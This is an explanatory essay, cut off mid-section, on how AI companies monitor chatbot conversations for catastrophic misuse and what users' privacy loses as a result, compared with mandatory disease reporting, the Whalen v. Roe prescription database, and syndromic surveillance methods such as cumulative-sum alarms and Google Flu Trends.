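# Monitoring AI Use for Catastrophic Misuse While Respecting User Privacy

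## How AI companies monitor use, and what users can lose

Companies that offer AI models over the internet, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), examine users' messages and the models' replies, mainly to enforce their own rules. This usage monitoring may be fully automated or may involve a human reader. The rules range from bans on harassment to bans on weapons development. The most serious violations are catastrophic misuse, which means using an AI model to help cause mass casualties or very large damage, for instance by building a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Very few users attempt this, but a company that wants to find them has to examine everyone else's conversations too.

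### What happens to one conversation

When someone asks ChatGPT how a nerve agent acts on the body, the question goes to OpenAI's servers, where the model writes an answer. According to its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI also receives the user's IP address, the time and details of the device, and it reserves the right to monitor "any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms."

Automated systems do the first round of checking. In *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), OpenAI names four kinds. Classifiers sort text or images into categories, such as permitted and suspect. Reasoning models are language models that work through a case in steps before judging it. Hash-matching compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal material, and blocklists hold items that trigger a match automatically. The checking extends beyond single messages because a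 message that looks harmless can be part of a worrying pattern across one long conversation or several, as OpenAI notes in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

An ordinary ChatGPT conversation stays in the user's account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then removes it from its systems within 30 days, unless the company has a safety or legal reason to keep it longer. If no automated system flags the conversation or account for possible misuse and nobody reports the user, normally no one reads the conversation as part of the safety process.

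When an exchange is flagged, human reviewers at OpenAI look at it, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behavior over time, because software can detect a signal of concern but miss the intent behind it. In the nerve agent example, the decision may depend on whether the rest of the conversation is about a pharmacology exam. The reviewer can dismiss the case, send it on for closer examination or find a violation. A violation may lead to a warning, a restriction or a ban, and after a ban OpenAI also tries to close the user's other accounts and stop new ones. The user can appeal. If OpenAI sees an imminent and credible risk to other people, it reports the user to the police without waiting for a legal demand, which is called a referral.

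Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In the same months, users filed 52,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans. This success rate of about 3 percent is weak evidence of how accurate the bans were, because there were fewer than four appeals for every hundred bans. The total also covers bans for every reason, including using Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, so readers cannot tell from it how many people wanted help with a weapon.

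### What the company keeps

The content of a stored conversation is the text and files that the user sends and the model returns. Its metadata is information about the exchange or the account, such as a name, an email address, payment details or the time of a request. Under its government data request policy (2026), OpenAI gives American police content only if they have a warrant or its equivalent, but a subpoena, which often doesn't need a judge's approval, can be enough for metadata.

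Classifiers blur the line between content and metadata because they turn one into the other. A stored score from a classifier that searches for weapons questions reveals roughly what a conversation was about, even after the company has deleted the text. According to *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven. It may also keep chats as necessary to combat violations of its rules, so the two-year limit is not firm.

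Retention, the keeping of prompts and replies after the model has answered, also depends on how a person reaches the model. A consumer has an account with the developer and accepts its privacy policy, while a business often connects its own software to the model through an application programming interface (API), under a contract that governs the data. By default, OpenAI creates abuse-monitoring logs for API use and keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if the company reasonably needs them to protect its services or a third party from harm. The logs can contain prompts, replies and classifier results, so an investigator who receives a flag can see what led up to it. Anthropic, in *How long do you store my organization's data?*, sets the same 30-day default for its API, with similar exceptions.

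Some business customers get zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no prompts or replies after processing, with narrow exceptions. Their employees may still lack privacy within the company. Administrators of a ChatGPT business account can open its users' conversations.

Safety monitoring is separate from training, in which a developer uses conversations to improve its models. A ChatGPT user can switch training off, but monitoring continues. The two overlap in the handling of flagged conversations. When Anthropic moved to training on consumer chats by default in September 2025, Wheeler (2025) noted in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that the company could still process flagged conversations from users who had opted out. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy specified that it could use flagged conversations to train models for its trust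 and safety team. A flagged chat may therefore help train later safety classifiers even if the user has opted out of training.

### The Stanford study of privacy policies

Outsiders know about these practices largely from the companies' own documents. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study of those documents. It covers six US developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), which by some estimates hold close to 90 percent of the American chatbot market. For each company's consumer chatbot, the Stanford team started with the main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025, then followed its links and opened accounts to see what else a new user would meet. Team members coded the resulting 28 documents by hand, using categories drawn mostly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second member checked each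 coding.

All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. The researchers inferred this for Amazon from a notice in the chatbot's interface, because its written policies did not mention the subject, and for Anthropic they counted the change that took effect in September 2025. Business customers' chats were mostly excluded by default. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which paying organizations get privacy automatically and consumers have to opt out, if they can. The team found no clear way to opt out at Meta.

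King and colleagues write that every developer appeared to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks, but their comparison table lists only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as doing so. The discrepancy probably depends on whether one counts a few flagged chats or only the general store of chats. Google kept chats for 18 months by default and kept those that human reviewers had seen for three years, after disconnecting them from the user's account. Google and OpenAI disclosed that people might read chats for training purposes, and Google told users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see.

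The study examines what companies disclose, so it cannot establish what they do. Its findings also go out of date quickly, as Anthropic's change during the research showed. Its most lasting finding may be that company disclosures are hard to piece together. The researchers needed six documents to work out OpenAI's practices alone, and an ordinary user is unlikely to find more than one.

### Why a chat can reveal more than a search

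*Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) contrasts search queries, which are usually a few keywords, with prompts, which often describe symptoms, a legal problem or money trouble in detail. King and colleagues give the example of a person with HIV. The diagnosis alone is sensitive, but someone asking for advice may also explain that the infection came from injecting drugs. The model's follow-up questions draw out more, and users can upload whole documents. Even an ordinary request can reveal personal information. In Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), Jennifer King imagines a system that classes a user as medically vulnerable after they ask for heart-friendly recipes.

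*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) found personal data in 35 percent of conversations in the full ChatGPT histories of 300 people, who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. Health was the most common topic. The participants were regular users with at least 100 conversations each. The 35 percent figure is approximate because a language model did the labeling, with 79 percent accuracy for personal data. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) found a similar rate among users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, where 34.5 percent of 1.24 million messages contained personal information.

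Zaman and Garimella then removed the messages in which users stated their age, gender, religion or similar facts, and asked a language model to guess the users' traits from the rest. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Deleting names and explicit statements therefore does not make a chat history anonymous. But the model mistook half of the women for men, often because they had asked technical questions, and it failed to identify any user over 45.

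For 212 Indian users, the researchers also had Google and YouTube histories. ChatGPT logs gave the best guesses about age, education and voting preference, while search histories did better on gender, religion and income. A search history can therefore be just as intrusive as a chat log, although chats are commonly said to be more revealing. Conversations add context to the facts, including the user's reasons and worries.

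People also tell chatbots these things with a mistaken idea of who can read them. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) often said they told chatbots things they would not tell another person, because it felt private and free of judgment. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that some users assume the confidentiality of therapy applies, which it does not. In a survey for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82 percent of respondents rated chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive, above the contents of their email and below their phone calls.

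### Three things a user can lose

Monitoring can injure a user in different ways, and a safeguard that protects against one may do nothing about another.

People have an interest in controlling who learns something about them. A patient who tells a doctor about a pregnancy has not agreed to tell an employer, and can object if the employer finds out, even if no harm results. A human reviewer who opens a flagged conversation affects this interest. It is more disputed whether a classifier does. If software scans a message, finds nothing and discards the result, no person has learned anything, and it is hard to say what control the user has lost. But scans also determine which conversations people read, and a false flag can expose a conversation to a reviewer when the user wanted to keep it private. Limits on who may read conversations, and on what they see, do most to protect this interest.

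A second interest is the freedom to explore ideas unobserved. Someone may want to think through a religious doubt, read about extremist movements or ask how a poison works for the plot of a novel, and may drop the question on learning that a system is checking it. This loss can occur even if no human ever looks, because knowing that someone might look changes the person's behavior. Automated scanning is therefore much less reassuring for this interest than for the first. There is some evidence that surveillance deters lawful activity. King and colleagues cite a relevant distinction by the legal scholar Ryan Calo between subjective privacy harm, which comes from unwanted observation itself, and objective harm, which comes from the unexpected or coerced use of information against the person.

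The third interest, protection against later use of the record, concerns objective harm. A company may store a conversation for one purpose, and someone else may later want it for another. In 2025 a court hearing The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve consumer chats, including deleted ones. OpenAI, which was fighting the order, reported in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the obligation ended on September 26, 2025. It said it was still holding some data from April to September because the newspaper continued to demand it. The order did not cover business customers with zero data retention because OpenAI had not stored their data.

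Governments are also requesting more user data. OpenAI received 75 government requests for content and 224 for other data in the second half of 2025. *Trust & transparency* reports 146 and 620 for the first half of 2026. In a case that Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* described as possibly the first of its kind, US investigators of child sex crimes sought a user's identity through prompts the person had typed. Few people would object to that investigation. But Stanford CIS (2025), a center for internet law, asked what would follow if a warrant named no account and demanded everyone whose chats contained a given prompt, at a time when governments were pursuing people and activities they disfavored. Keeping chats only briefly is the strongest protection against this kind of use, but it is also the biggest obstacle for investigators who need to reconstruct months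 of preparation for an attack.

### The question monitoring raises

Police ordinarily suspect a particular person before they intrude on that person's privacy with a search. A company that monitors usage examines everyone first, and any suspicion comes from what it finds. What would justify examining a very large number of people to find a very small number of dangerous ones?

The obvious justification for monitoring AI use is the size of the possible harm, since one successful attack with a biological weapon could kill more people than any crime the police normally investigate. But the same systems that could catch a weapon builder also enforce rules on harassment and many other things, and a reason strong enough to justify monitoring for weapons may be far too weak to justify it for the rest. The size of the harm also doesn't settle how well the systems work, or whether something less intrusive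 would work as well. Governments faced a version of this problem long before chatbots existed, when they began to require doctors to report patients with certain infectious diseases.

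## Mandatory disease reporting

A doctor in the United States who diagnoses tuberculosis has to report the patient to the health department, even if the patient objects, because tuberculosis is a notifiable condition, one that the law requires doctors or laboratories to report. England and Wales introduced a national duty to report in 1889, and by 1901 it had spread throughout the United States, according to *The Application of Australian Rights Protections to the Use of Hepatitis C*. The duty overrides patient confidentiality to protect other people, and governments have argued for more than a century about when it may do so. An AI company that reports a user to the police also overrides confidentiality to protect others, but it has far fewer rules to follow.

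### What the duty consists of

In the United States, state and local laws set public lists of the conditions that must be reported. Health departments pass some of the reports on to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, which monitors about 120 conditions nationally, according to CDC's *What is Case Surveillance?*. To add one, officials write a position statement, and state and local health departments vote on it at an annual meeting, according to CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System*. Doctors can therefore look up what they must report, and critics can find out who added a disease and why.

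A case definition specifies the evidence needed to count a case. *Guidelines for National Human Immunodeficiency Virus Case Surveillance* (Fleming, Ward and colleagues, 1999) gives CDC's definition for HIV. The definition requires laboratory or clinical evidence specific to the infection, so a doctor's suspicion alone is not enough. It has separate criteria for children under 18 months because the tests perform differently in infants.

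The law also specifies who must report, usually the doctor who makes the diagnosis and the laboratory that runs the test, and who receives the report, usually the local or state health department. Deadlines vary with the disease. New York City allowed 24 hours for tuberculosis in 1897, while CDC's standard for HIV was met if two thirds of reports arrived within six months of diagnosis. An HIV report includes the patient's identity, date of birth, sex, race and residence, the date of diagnosis and the likely route of infection. The law limits what the recipient may do with the report. Federal statutes prohibit CDC from releasing HIV data for criminal, civil or administrative proceedings, but states vary in how they protect their own records.

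### From a positive test to the patient's partners

When a patient tests positive for HIV at a clinic in New York State, both the laboratory and the doctor must report the patient by name under a law that took effect in June 2000. The doctor must also report any known partners and screen for partner violence, as The Royal Gazette's *Name-based HIV reporting doesn't deter from testing* describes. The screening matters because a violent partner may attack the patient on learning of the diagnosis.

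A laboratory report usually lacks the patient's history, so under CDC's guidelines, health department staff ask the patient's doctor to confirm the infection and say how it probably occurred. They use the patient's name to check whether another clinic has already reported the same person. They also need names to find the patient's sexual partners, or people who shared needles with the patient, and offer them testing and treatment. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2017) considers names or other specific identifiers essential for this step.

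The state removes the patient's name and encrypts the rest of the case report before sending it to CDC, so CDC can count the patient without learning who they are. An anonymous test generates no report until a doctor or clinic diagnoses the infection under the patient's name.

### New York's tuberculosis rule

After Robert Koch published his research on the cause of tuberculosis in 1882, doctors could regard it as infectious and preventable. Hermann Biggs, a pathologist who advised New York City's Department of Health, concluded that the city could control the disease only by registering every case. Biggs's own account, *A Brief History of the Campaign Against Tuberculosis in New York City* (1908), is detailed but partisan.

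In 1894 the city required hospitals and clinics to report their cases but only asked private doctors to do so. It also offered doctors a free test, with next-day results from the city's laboratory for sputum samples left at a depot, but the laboratory refused any sample that came without the patient's registration details. Reports roughly doubled in two years. In 1897 the Board of Health extended the requirement to every doctor, who had to send in the patient's full name, age and address within 24 hours of first seeing the patient.

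Doctors fought the rule. In 1898 the city's two largest medical societies condemned it, and bills to strip the board of its power over tuberculosis failed in two successive sessions of the state legislature, narrowly by Biggs's account. British doctors had complained that notification broke a confidence enshrined in the Hippocratic oath. *The Voluntary Notification of Consumption* (1899), a medical editorial, accepted that health officers needed to know where tuberculosis was spreading, but saw great difficulty in doctors telling them unless a statute compelled it. On this view, compulsion makes the disclosure more acceptable because the decision no longer rests with the individual doctor.

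By 1908 Biggs estimated that doctors were reporting at least 90 percent of the recognized lung cases in Manhattan and the Bronx. He credited the board's care in protecting patients and doctors. Pressure from the department also helped. It compared deaths with earlier reports and summoned some doctors who had not reported a case, though it rarely prosecuted.

A report could help the patient. Inspectors, and later nurses, visited homes, explained how to avoid infecting the family, and could recommend charity. But the city's powers also grew. From 1902, landlords and janitors had to report when a tenant with tuberculosis moved out, and the department held some patients in hospital against their will.

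Biggs's figures do not establish that reporting saved lives, because tuberculosis deaths in Manhattan and the Bronx fell faster before the rule than after it. Annual deaths fell from 4.92 per 1,000 residents in 1881 to 3.51 in 1893, before any reporting began, and from 2.98 in 1897 to 2.68 in 1907.

### Whalen v. Roe

In 1972 New York's legislature required the state to collect the names of patients prescribed certain drugs that have medical uses but also an illegal market, including opiates, methadone and amphetamines. It wanted to catch stolen prescriptions, patients who went from doctor to doctor, and doctors who overprescribed. Pharmacists sent a copy of each prescription, with the patient's name, address and age, to the state health department, which received about 100,000 a month and entered them into a computer. Patients and doctors sued, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the system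 in *Whalen v. Roe* (1977).

This file resembles AI monitoring more than a tuberculosis register does, because most of the people in it were presumably using a drug lawfully, and the state held all their names to find the few who were not. At the reported rate, about two million forms would have arrived in the first 20 months. Investigators used the computer data in two cases of suspected overuse by patients during that time.

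A lower court had struck down the names requirement because the state could not show it was necessary. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that a state does not have to prove necessity before it tries a reasonable measure against a serious problem. The legislature had followed the advice of a commission, which had consulted officials in California and Illinois about similar systems. The file might deter misuse even if it detected little, and if it proved a waste of money, the legislature could repeal it.

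The Court identified two privacy interests, one in avoiding disclosure of personal matters and one in making important decisions independently. It concluded that the system did not seriously threaten either, in large part because of the safeguards. The department kept the forms in a vault and destroyed them after five years. The computer had no outside connections, 17 employees had access to the files, and willful disclosure was punishable by up to a year in prison. The Court also noted that doctors already had to report venereal disease, child abuse and injuries from deadly weapons.

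The patients had some evidence of harm. One child had stopped taking a drug for fear of stigma, and one adult now got his drugs in another state. The Court accepted that the file had discouraged some use, but pointed out that patients were still filling about 100,000 prescriptions a month. That number does not measure how many others stayed away, because nobody knew how many prescriptions patients would have filled without the file.

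The Court declined to rule on leaks, or on systems without comparable security. It also distinguished the file from "unannounced, narrowly focused intrusions" in criminal investigations. Justice William Brennan, who agreed with the result, warned that central computer storage greatly increased the potential for abuse and that future technology might need to be limited. The case therefore gives limited support to an ethical argument for a similar database. The Court considered whether the law was reasonable but did not answer the lower court's question of whether the state needed the names.

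### Reporting HIV by name

The dispute over HIV produced better evidence on whether reporting deters people from getting tested. In the 1990s, states collected reports of AIDS, the late stage of HIV infection. New drugs then delayed AIDS in many patients, so AIDS reports no longer showed how HIV was spreading. The CDC therefore wanted every state to report HIV infections too. Community representatives feared that the records might leak and that people at risk would put off testing.

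Some states tried using codes instead of names. A trial in Maryland and Texas found that reporting was nearly 50 percent incomplete, partly because medical and laboratory records often lacked the Social Security number that the code required. A later evaluation at a public testing site in Maryland put completeness at 88 percent, but Texas stopped using codes. CDC advised states to use names in 1999, and by April 2008 all 50 did, according to CDC.

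CDC's *HIV Testing Among Populations at Risk for HIV Infection* reports on interviews with 2,570 people in nine states in 1995 and 1996. Interviewers recruited gay and bisexual men in bars, drug injectors on the street and heterosexuals in clinics for sexually transmitted diseases. Among those not known to have HIV, 84 percent said they were likely to take a test in the next year if they could do so anonymously. Without an anonymous option, the figure was 72 percent if results were not reported, 73 percent if they were reported by code and 61 percent if they were reported by name. But among people who had never taken a test, only 2 percent gave name reporting as their main reason, while a quarter gave fear of the result.

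Studies of actual behavior found that reporting HIV cases by name had little effect on testing. The CDC and six states compared the number of HIV tests at public sites in the year before and the year after reporting by name began. The number rose in four states and fell in two, and neither fall was statistically significant. California Healthline's *HIV/AIDS* reported that testing still fell among gay men in Louisiana and Tennessee, and among drug injectors in Louisiana, Michigan and New Jersey. *The effect of name-based reporting and partner notification on HIV testing* (Tesoriero, Battles and colleagues, 2008) found no decline in testing in New York after the state's law took effect.

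The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) opposed reporting HIV cases by name. It cited a survey that measured people's CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, when they first tested positive. The average count was 225 in states that reported names and 304 in states without reporting. The lower count suggests that people tested later in their infection, but states differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reporting law.

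The studies suggest that name reporting deterred few Americans, perhaps partly because few had heard of it. In the nine-state survey, only 19 percent of respondents in name-reporting states knew their state's policy, and Tesoriero and colleagues also found limited awareness. The behavior of people who did not know about the policy cannot show how informed people would react to it. Most states also kept anonymous testing, so those who most feared being on a government list could stay off it and still learn their result.

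The effect of mandatory reporting also depends on other laws. The review *Stigma reduction in relation to HIV test uptake* describes research linking mandatory reporting to lower testing in several African countries, including Uganda. Laws against homosexuality there made exposure dangerous for gay men.

### What health-privacy law and the WHO allow

The US health-privacy rule generally stops doctors, hospitals and insurers from disclosing a patient's records without permission. An exception in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) lets them give information to a public health authority that is legally authorized to collect it to prevent or control disease, injury or disability. The duty to report comes from state and local laws rather than this exception, and a separate provision lets doctors comply with those laws within the limits each one sets.

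Whether information may be disclosed depends partly on who receives it. According to HHS's *Public Health*, guidance from the federal health department, a hospital may report child abuse to the police when the law authorizes the police to receive such reports. For public health disclosures, the sender must also share only the minimum necessary information, but may reasonably rely on the health authority's judgment of what is necessary, as Healthcare Innovation's *ONC, OCR Clarify Permitted Disclosures of PHI for Public Health Activities* explains. The authority therefore has considerable influence over how much information it can get.

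Under the WHO's 17 ethical guidelines on disease surveillance, published in 2017, health authorities do not need consent when they require complete data and have the relevant protections in place. The WHO justifies this by reciprocity, reasoning that everyone owes a contribution because everyone is likely to benefit from surveillance. It accepts the use of names where staff need them to remove duplicates, link records or trace contacts, but says anonymous data may be enough above the local level. It also says that health agencies sharing records should send only what the purpose requires and apply the stricter of their privacy standards.

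The WHO is much more restrictive about sharing data with agencies that might act against the people in the records. Under its guidelines, the police, security services and benefits offices should usually get identifiable data only with a compelling justification and after legal due process. Patients who expect the police to see their records may avoid care or give false answers. The WHO says it is unclear whether private firms have any obligation to share the data they hold with officials.

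### The argument for compulsory reporting

These laws and guidelines rest on an argument that one can state in four premises.

1. The condition endangers other people.
2. The recipient of the report can do something useful with it.
3. Voluntary reports, or reports without names, would not be adequate.
4. The information stays confidential after the report.

If all four are true, the law may require a report without the patient's consent.

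Tuberculosis is plainly a danger to others. Lead poisoning, which is also reportable, is a less direct danger. The patient can't infect anyone, but the source of the lead may also poison neighbors.

*Ethical issues in epidemiologic research and public health practice* gives the rule that nobody should collect surveillance data that will not be used, but usefulness can be hard to establish. Supporters of HIV name reporting expected it to help health workers reach partners and bring patients into care. A study led by Dennis Osmond, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, found no effect on either, good or bad (UCSF, 1999). Reporting names still produced better counts, but that is a weaker reason to keep a list of infected people than treating them would be. The ethics of surveillance can also change when a treatment becomes available. In the early years of HIV, ethicists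 accepted surveys that tested people without telling them the result, because doctors had no treatment to offer. Once they had one, guidelines came to recommend giving results to participants who agreed to hear them.

New York's reports were already rising quickly while private doctors could still choose whether to report, which leaves some doubt about how much making reporting mandatory added. Whether a less intrusive alternative would work also depends partly on technology. Replacing names with codes worked badly in the 1990s, but the WHO notes that encryption may now allow identifiers that nobody can trace back to a person, so a government that needed names in 1999 may not need them today.

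A patient who discloses a disease today depends on future officials to keep it confidential. According to the WHO, newspapers regularly printed the names and addresses of people with feared diseases until the 1960s. Legal penalties for disclosure and set dates for destroying records make a promise of confidentiality more credible, because they still apply after the officials who made it have left.

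### How far the argument carries over to AI misuse

Doctors report what they learn from patients who come for care or a test, without examining the whole population for infection. The argument for disease reporting therefore supports at most what an AI company does after it has found good evidence of misuse, not a search of all users to find that evidence. The prescription file in *Whalen v. Roe* comes closer to a general search, but the Court required little justification for it.

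The evidence also differs because misuse depends on intent. An HIV test detects an infection regardless of what the patient was thinking, but a question about a nerve agent does not by itself reveal why the user asked it. A list of forbidden questions therefore can't serve as a case definition. A workable definition would also need signs of purpose, such as a named target or an attempt to buy materials, and a reviewer would still have to use judgment. Health departments verify laboratory reports with the doctor, and CDC's guidelines provide for removing cases reported in error. An AI company could likewise check its flags and remove mistaken ones, along with any classifier scores it has stored.

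A diagnosis is not an accusation, and patients often gain from treatment. Someone planning an attack, by contrast, wants to thwart the people who receive the report, and may disguise questions or switch to another model. Deterrence therefore has different effects in the two systems. A patient who avoids a test out of fear may go on infecting others, which harms public health. AI monitoring succeeds if it scares an attacker into giving up on AI, provided he finds no substitute, but it does harm if innocent users stop asking legitimate questions.

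The HIV studies offer only limited reassurance about those users, because most of the people in them did not know the rule and were dealing with a health department rather than the police. *Nondisclosure prosecutions and population health outcomes*, a study that did involve the police, found no significant change in HIV testing among men who have sex with men in Ottawa after publicity about prosecutions for hiding an infection. The researchers cautioned that many influences affect the decision to test, so the total could have stayed stable even if some people avoided testing.

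A health department can offer treatment, while AI companies usually report to the police. Medical reporting can also involve detention or the police, since New York detained tuberculosis patients and doctors in some places report child abuse to the police. But in those cases, public authorities decided who had to report and who could receive the information. An AI company sets its own threshold and decides for itself whether to report, much as the doctors in the 1899 editorial wanted to do.

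The company has a good answer to the charge of function creep, the use of data for purposes other than the one that justified collecting it. It can say that it monitors conversations partly to prevent attacks, so reporting one fits that purpose. But the WHO also wants due process before the police receive a name, and a voluntary referral gives them the name before anyone outside the company has checked the evidence.

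Much of the reporting duty can still apply despite these differences. A public list could limit referrals to a few kinds of catastrophic misuse, with outsiders voting on additions as health departments do. A written definition could state what evidence a reviewer must find. The rules could name the recipient in advance, perhaps a body that understands weapons better than a local police station, and limit each report to what that body needs. Penalties for using reports for other purposes, a fixed date for destroying the file, and regular checks on whether reports had been useful would all transfer easily.

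The automatic duty to report disease does not transfer to automated flags on AI use. New York could require a patient's name within 24 hours because a doctor had already diagnosed the disease. An automated flag is more like a symptom, so a law requiring companies to report every flag would give the police the names of people whose cases nobody had yet reviewed.

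## Syndromic surveillance and aggregate analysis of AI conversations

Health departments use syndromic surveillance to track symptoms, usually collected without names, and other early signals across a population, so that officials can notice an outbreak before doctors confirm its cause. The counterpart at an AI company is aggregate analysis, which studies many conversations together and reports patterns rather than individuals. Both methods offer some of the benefits of watching everyone without singling anyone out, but they are bad at finding one dangerous case among a very large number of ordinary ones, which a search for catastrophic misuse often requires.

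### From a complaint to an alarm

When a patient arrives at an emergency department, a clerk or triage nurse types in the chief complaint, a short phrase giving the reason for the visit. Health departments can use this phrase almost immediately, while laboratory results can take several days and billing records a year or more, according to *Utility of a near real-time emergency department syndromic surveillance system*. New York City's health department has monitored emergency visits this way since the autumn of 2001. *Evaluation of school absenteeism data for early outbreak detection, New York City* describes how the department has also checked ambulance calls, pharmacy sales and worker absences every day. People often buy cough medicine or stay home before they see a doctor, so pharmacy sales and absences may rise first.

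Software sorts each complaint into a syndrome, such as respiratory or gastrointestinal illness. *Evaluating the New York City Emergency Department Syndromic Surveillance* cautions that the counts show patterns in who seeks care, not diagnoses. A patient with early anthrax and one with flu could easily end up in the same category.

Hospitals typically remove patients' names, which aren't needed for counting, and send the complaint with the patient's age, sex, postal code and time of visit. They sometimes add a record number that only the hospital can match to a person. The health department compares each day's count with a baseline, the number it would expect without an outbreak, which it may adjust for the season and the day of the week.

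The department also needs a rule for how large an excess should raise an alarm. One common rule, the cumulative sum, adds up small excesses over several days:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − mean)/sd − k)

Here xₜ is today's count and Sₜ₋₁ is yesterday's total. The mean and the standard deviation (sd), which measures normal day-to-day variation, come from the baseline. The rule subtracts a small allowance, k, each day so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. It also stops the total from falling below zero so that a quiet week can't cancel out a later rise. The system raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold, h.

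Suppose a hospital normally sees 20 respiratory patients a day, with a standard deviation of 4, and the department sets k at 0.5 and h at 4.

| Day | Patients | (xₜ − mean)/sd | After subtracting k | Sₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 26 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 24 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 28 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 28 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 (alarm) |

No single day was more than two standard deviations above average, so a rule that looked at each day separately and required three standard deviations, or 32 patients, would have missed this rise. But each extra patient adds only 0.25 to the total, so one additional patient with anthrax on a normal day would barely change it.

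A lower threshold catches outbreaks sooner but produces more false alarms. *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance* (Jackson, Baer and colleagues, 2007) tested six alarm rules on daily counts from the Seattle area, holding each rule to an alert rate of 1 percent. At that rate, a department that tracked five syndromes at each of 20 hospitals would have 100 separate counts and get about one false alarm a day.

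After an alarm, investigators first look for a mundane explanation, such as a hospital that sent two days of records at once. They can check whether pharmacy sales or ambulance calls rose too. If the signal still looks real, they ask hospital staff to look at the charts of the patients whose records contributed to it. They learn names only if they need to test, treat or interview those patients, and everyone else in the data stays anonymous.

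### How well the systems detect outbreaks

Real outbreaks are too rare to test detection methods well, so researchers often rely on simulated ones. *Syndromic Surveillance for Local Outbreaks of Lower-Respiratory Infections* (van den Wijngaard, van Asten and colleagues, 2010) drew on records of 290,762 cases from Dutch hospitals over eight years, but used only two large outbreaks of Legionnaires' disease as known positives.

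The results for bioterrorism, the original reason for many of these systems, are mixed. In as many as half of the simulations in *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak*, syndromic surveillance detected the attack before a doctor diagnosed the first case. Detecting an attack even a day or two earlier could save many lives, because anthrax patients do much better with early treatment. But when the system was sensitive enough to detect a substantial share of outbreaks, it also raised frequent false alarms.

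Small outbreaks are much harder to find than large ones. *Epidemic surveillance in a low resource setting* tested the Solomon Islands' system in 2017 with outbreaks of different sizes. The system detected 12 percent of those that caused a small increase in patients and 41 percent of those that caused a very large one, with a false alert rate of 11 percent. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* reports that most earlier studies detected large, rapid rises well but had less success with smaller outbreaks.

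Performance also depends on the data source. The review *Syndromic Surveillance* describes a comparison of several sources during an influenza epidemic. Sensitivity, the share of real rises in illness that a source detects, was 32 percent for referrals of children with flu-like symptoms and 81 percent for emergency visits. Specificity, the share of normal periods in which a source correctly raises no alarm, ranged from 63 to 75 percent.

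Doctors can recognize a single strange case that aggregate counts would miss. In October 2001 a doctor in Florida identified the first victim of the anthrax letter attacks after seeing the bacteria in the patient's spinal fluid. The letters infected 22 people across several states, far too few to stand out in daily totals of fever and cough. *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks* gives a more routine example from Westchester County, New York, where telephone calls from emergency departments revealed several reportable or unusual events over nine months. The review classes the county's system as a complement to traditional reporting.

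Syndromic surveillance has proved more useful for tracking health problems that affect many people. Health departments use it to follow seasonal flu, and New York has used its system to study injuries and the effects of pollen and polluted air. It is less clear how often the data improve decisions. *The use of syndromic surveillance for decision-making during the H1N1 pandemic* observes that evaluators have paid less attention to this than to detection. Concern about a rare catastrophe therefore helped to justify systems whose clearest benefits have been in routine public health work. That is fairly harmless when the data contain no names, but it would be more serious if fear of an attack had justified identifying everyone.

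### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from the frequency of certain search terms. Its engineers had compared 50 million common searches with several years of CDC figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness, and kept the 45 that fit best. The estimates were available within about a day, while the CDC's figures took one to two weeks. Google published only totals, so nobody outside the company could see who had searched for what.

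Google Flu Trends largely missed the first wave of swine flu in the spring of 2009, which came outside the usual season. Google revised the model, but in the winter of 2012–13 it estimated roughly twice as many flu-related doctor visits as the CDC reported. The political scientist David Lazer and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2014 that Google's estimates had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks. A simple projection from the CDC's two-week-old figures would have been more accurate. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

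One problem was that, with 50 million candidate search terms and little more than a thousand data points to fit, some terms would match flu seasons by chance. Another was that search behavior changed, because news coverage sent healthy people looking for information and Google altered its search engine in ways that may have encouraged more health searches. Lazer's team also found that combining the search data with the CDC's figures worked better than using either alone, so the searches did contain useful information but needed regular correction against data on patients whom doctors had seen.

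This problem is harder for an AI company because people's use of chatbots changes with every new model, and the company has very few confirmed cases of catastrophic misuse with which to correct its estimates.

### How Clio works

In 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a system that uses Claude to find patterns across large numbers of conversations. Suppose a user asks for help with a résumé and pastes in her name, address and employer. In research on general usage, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the following steps:

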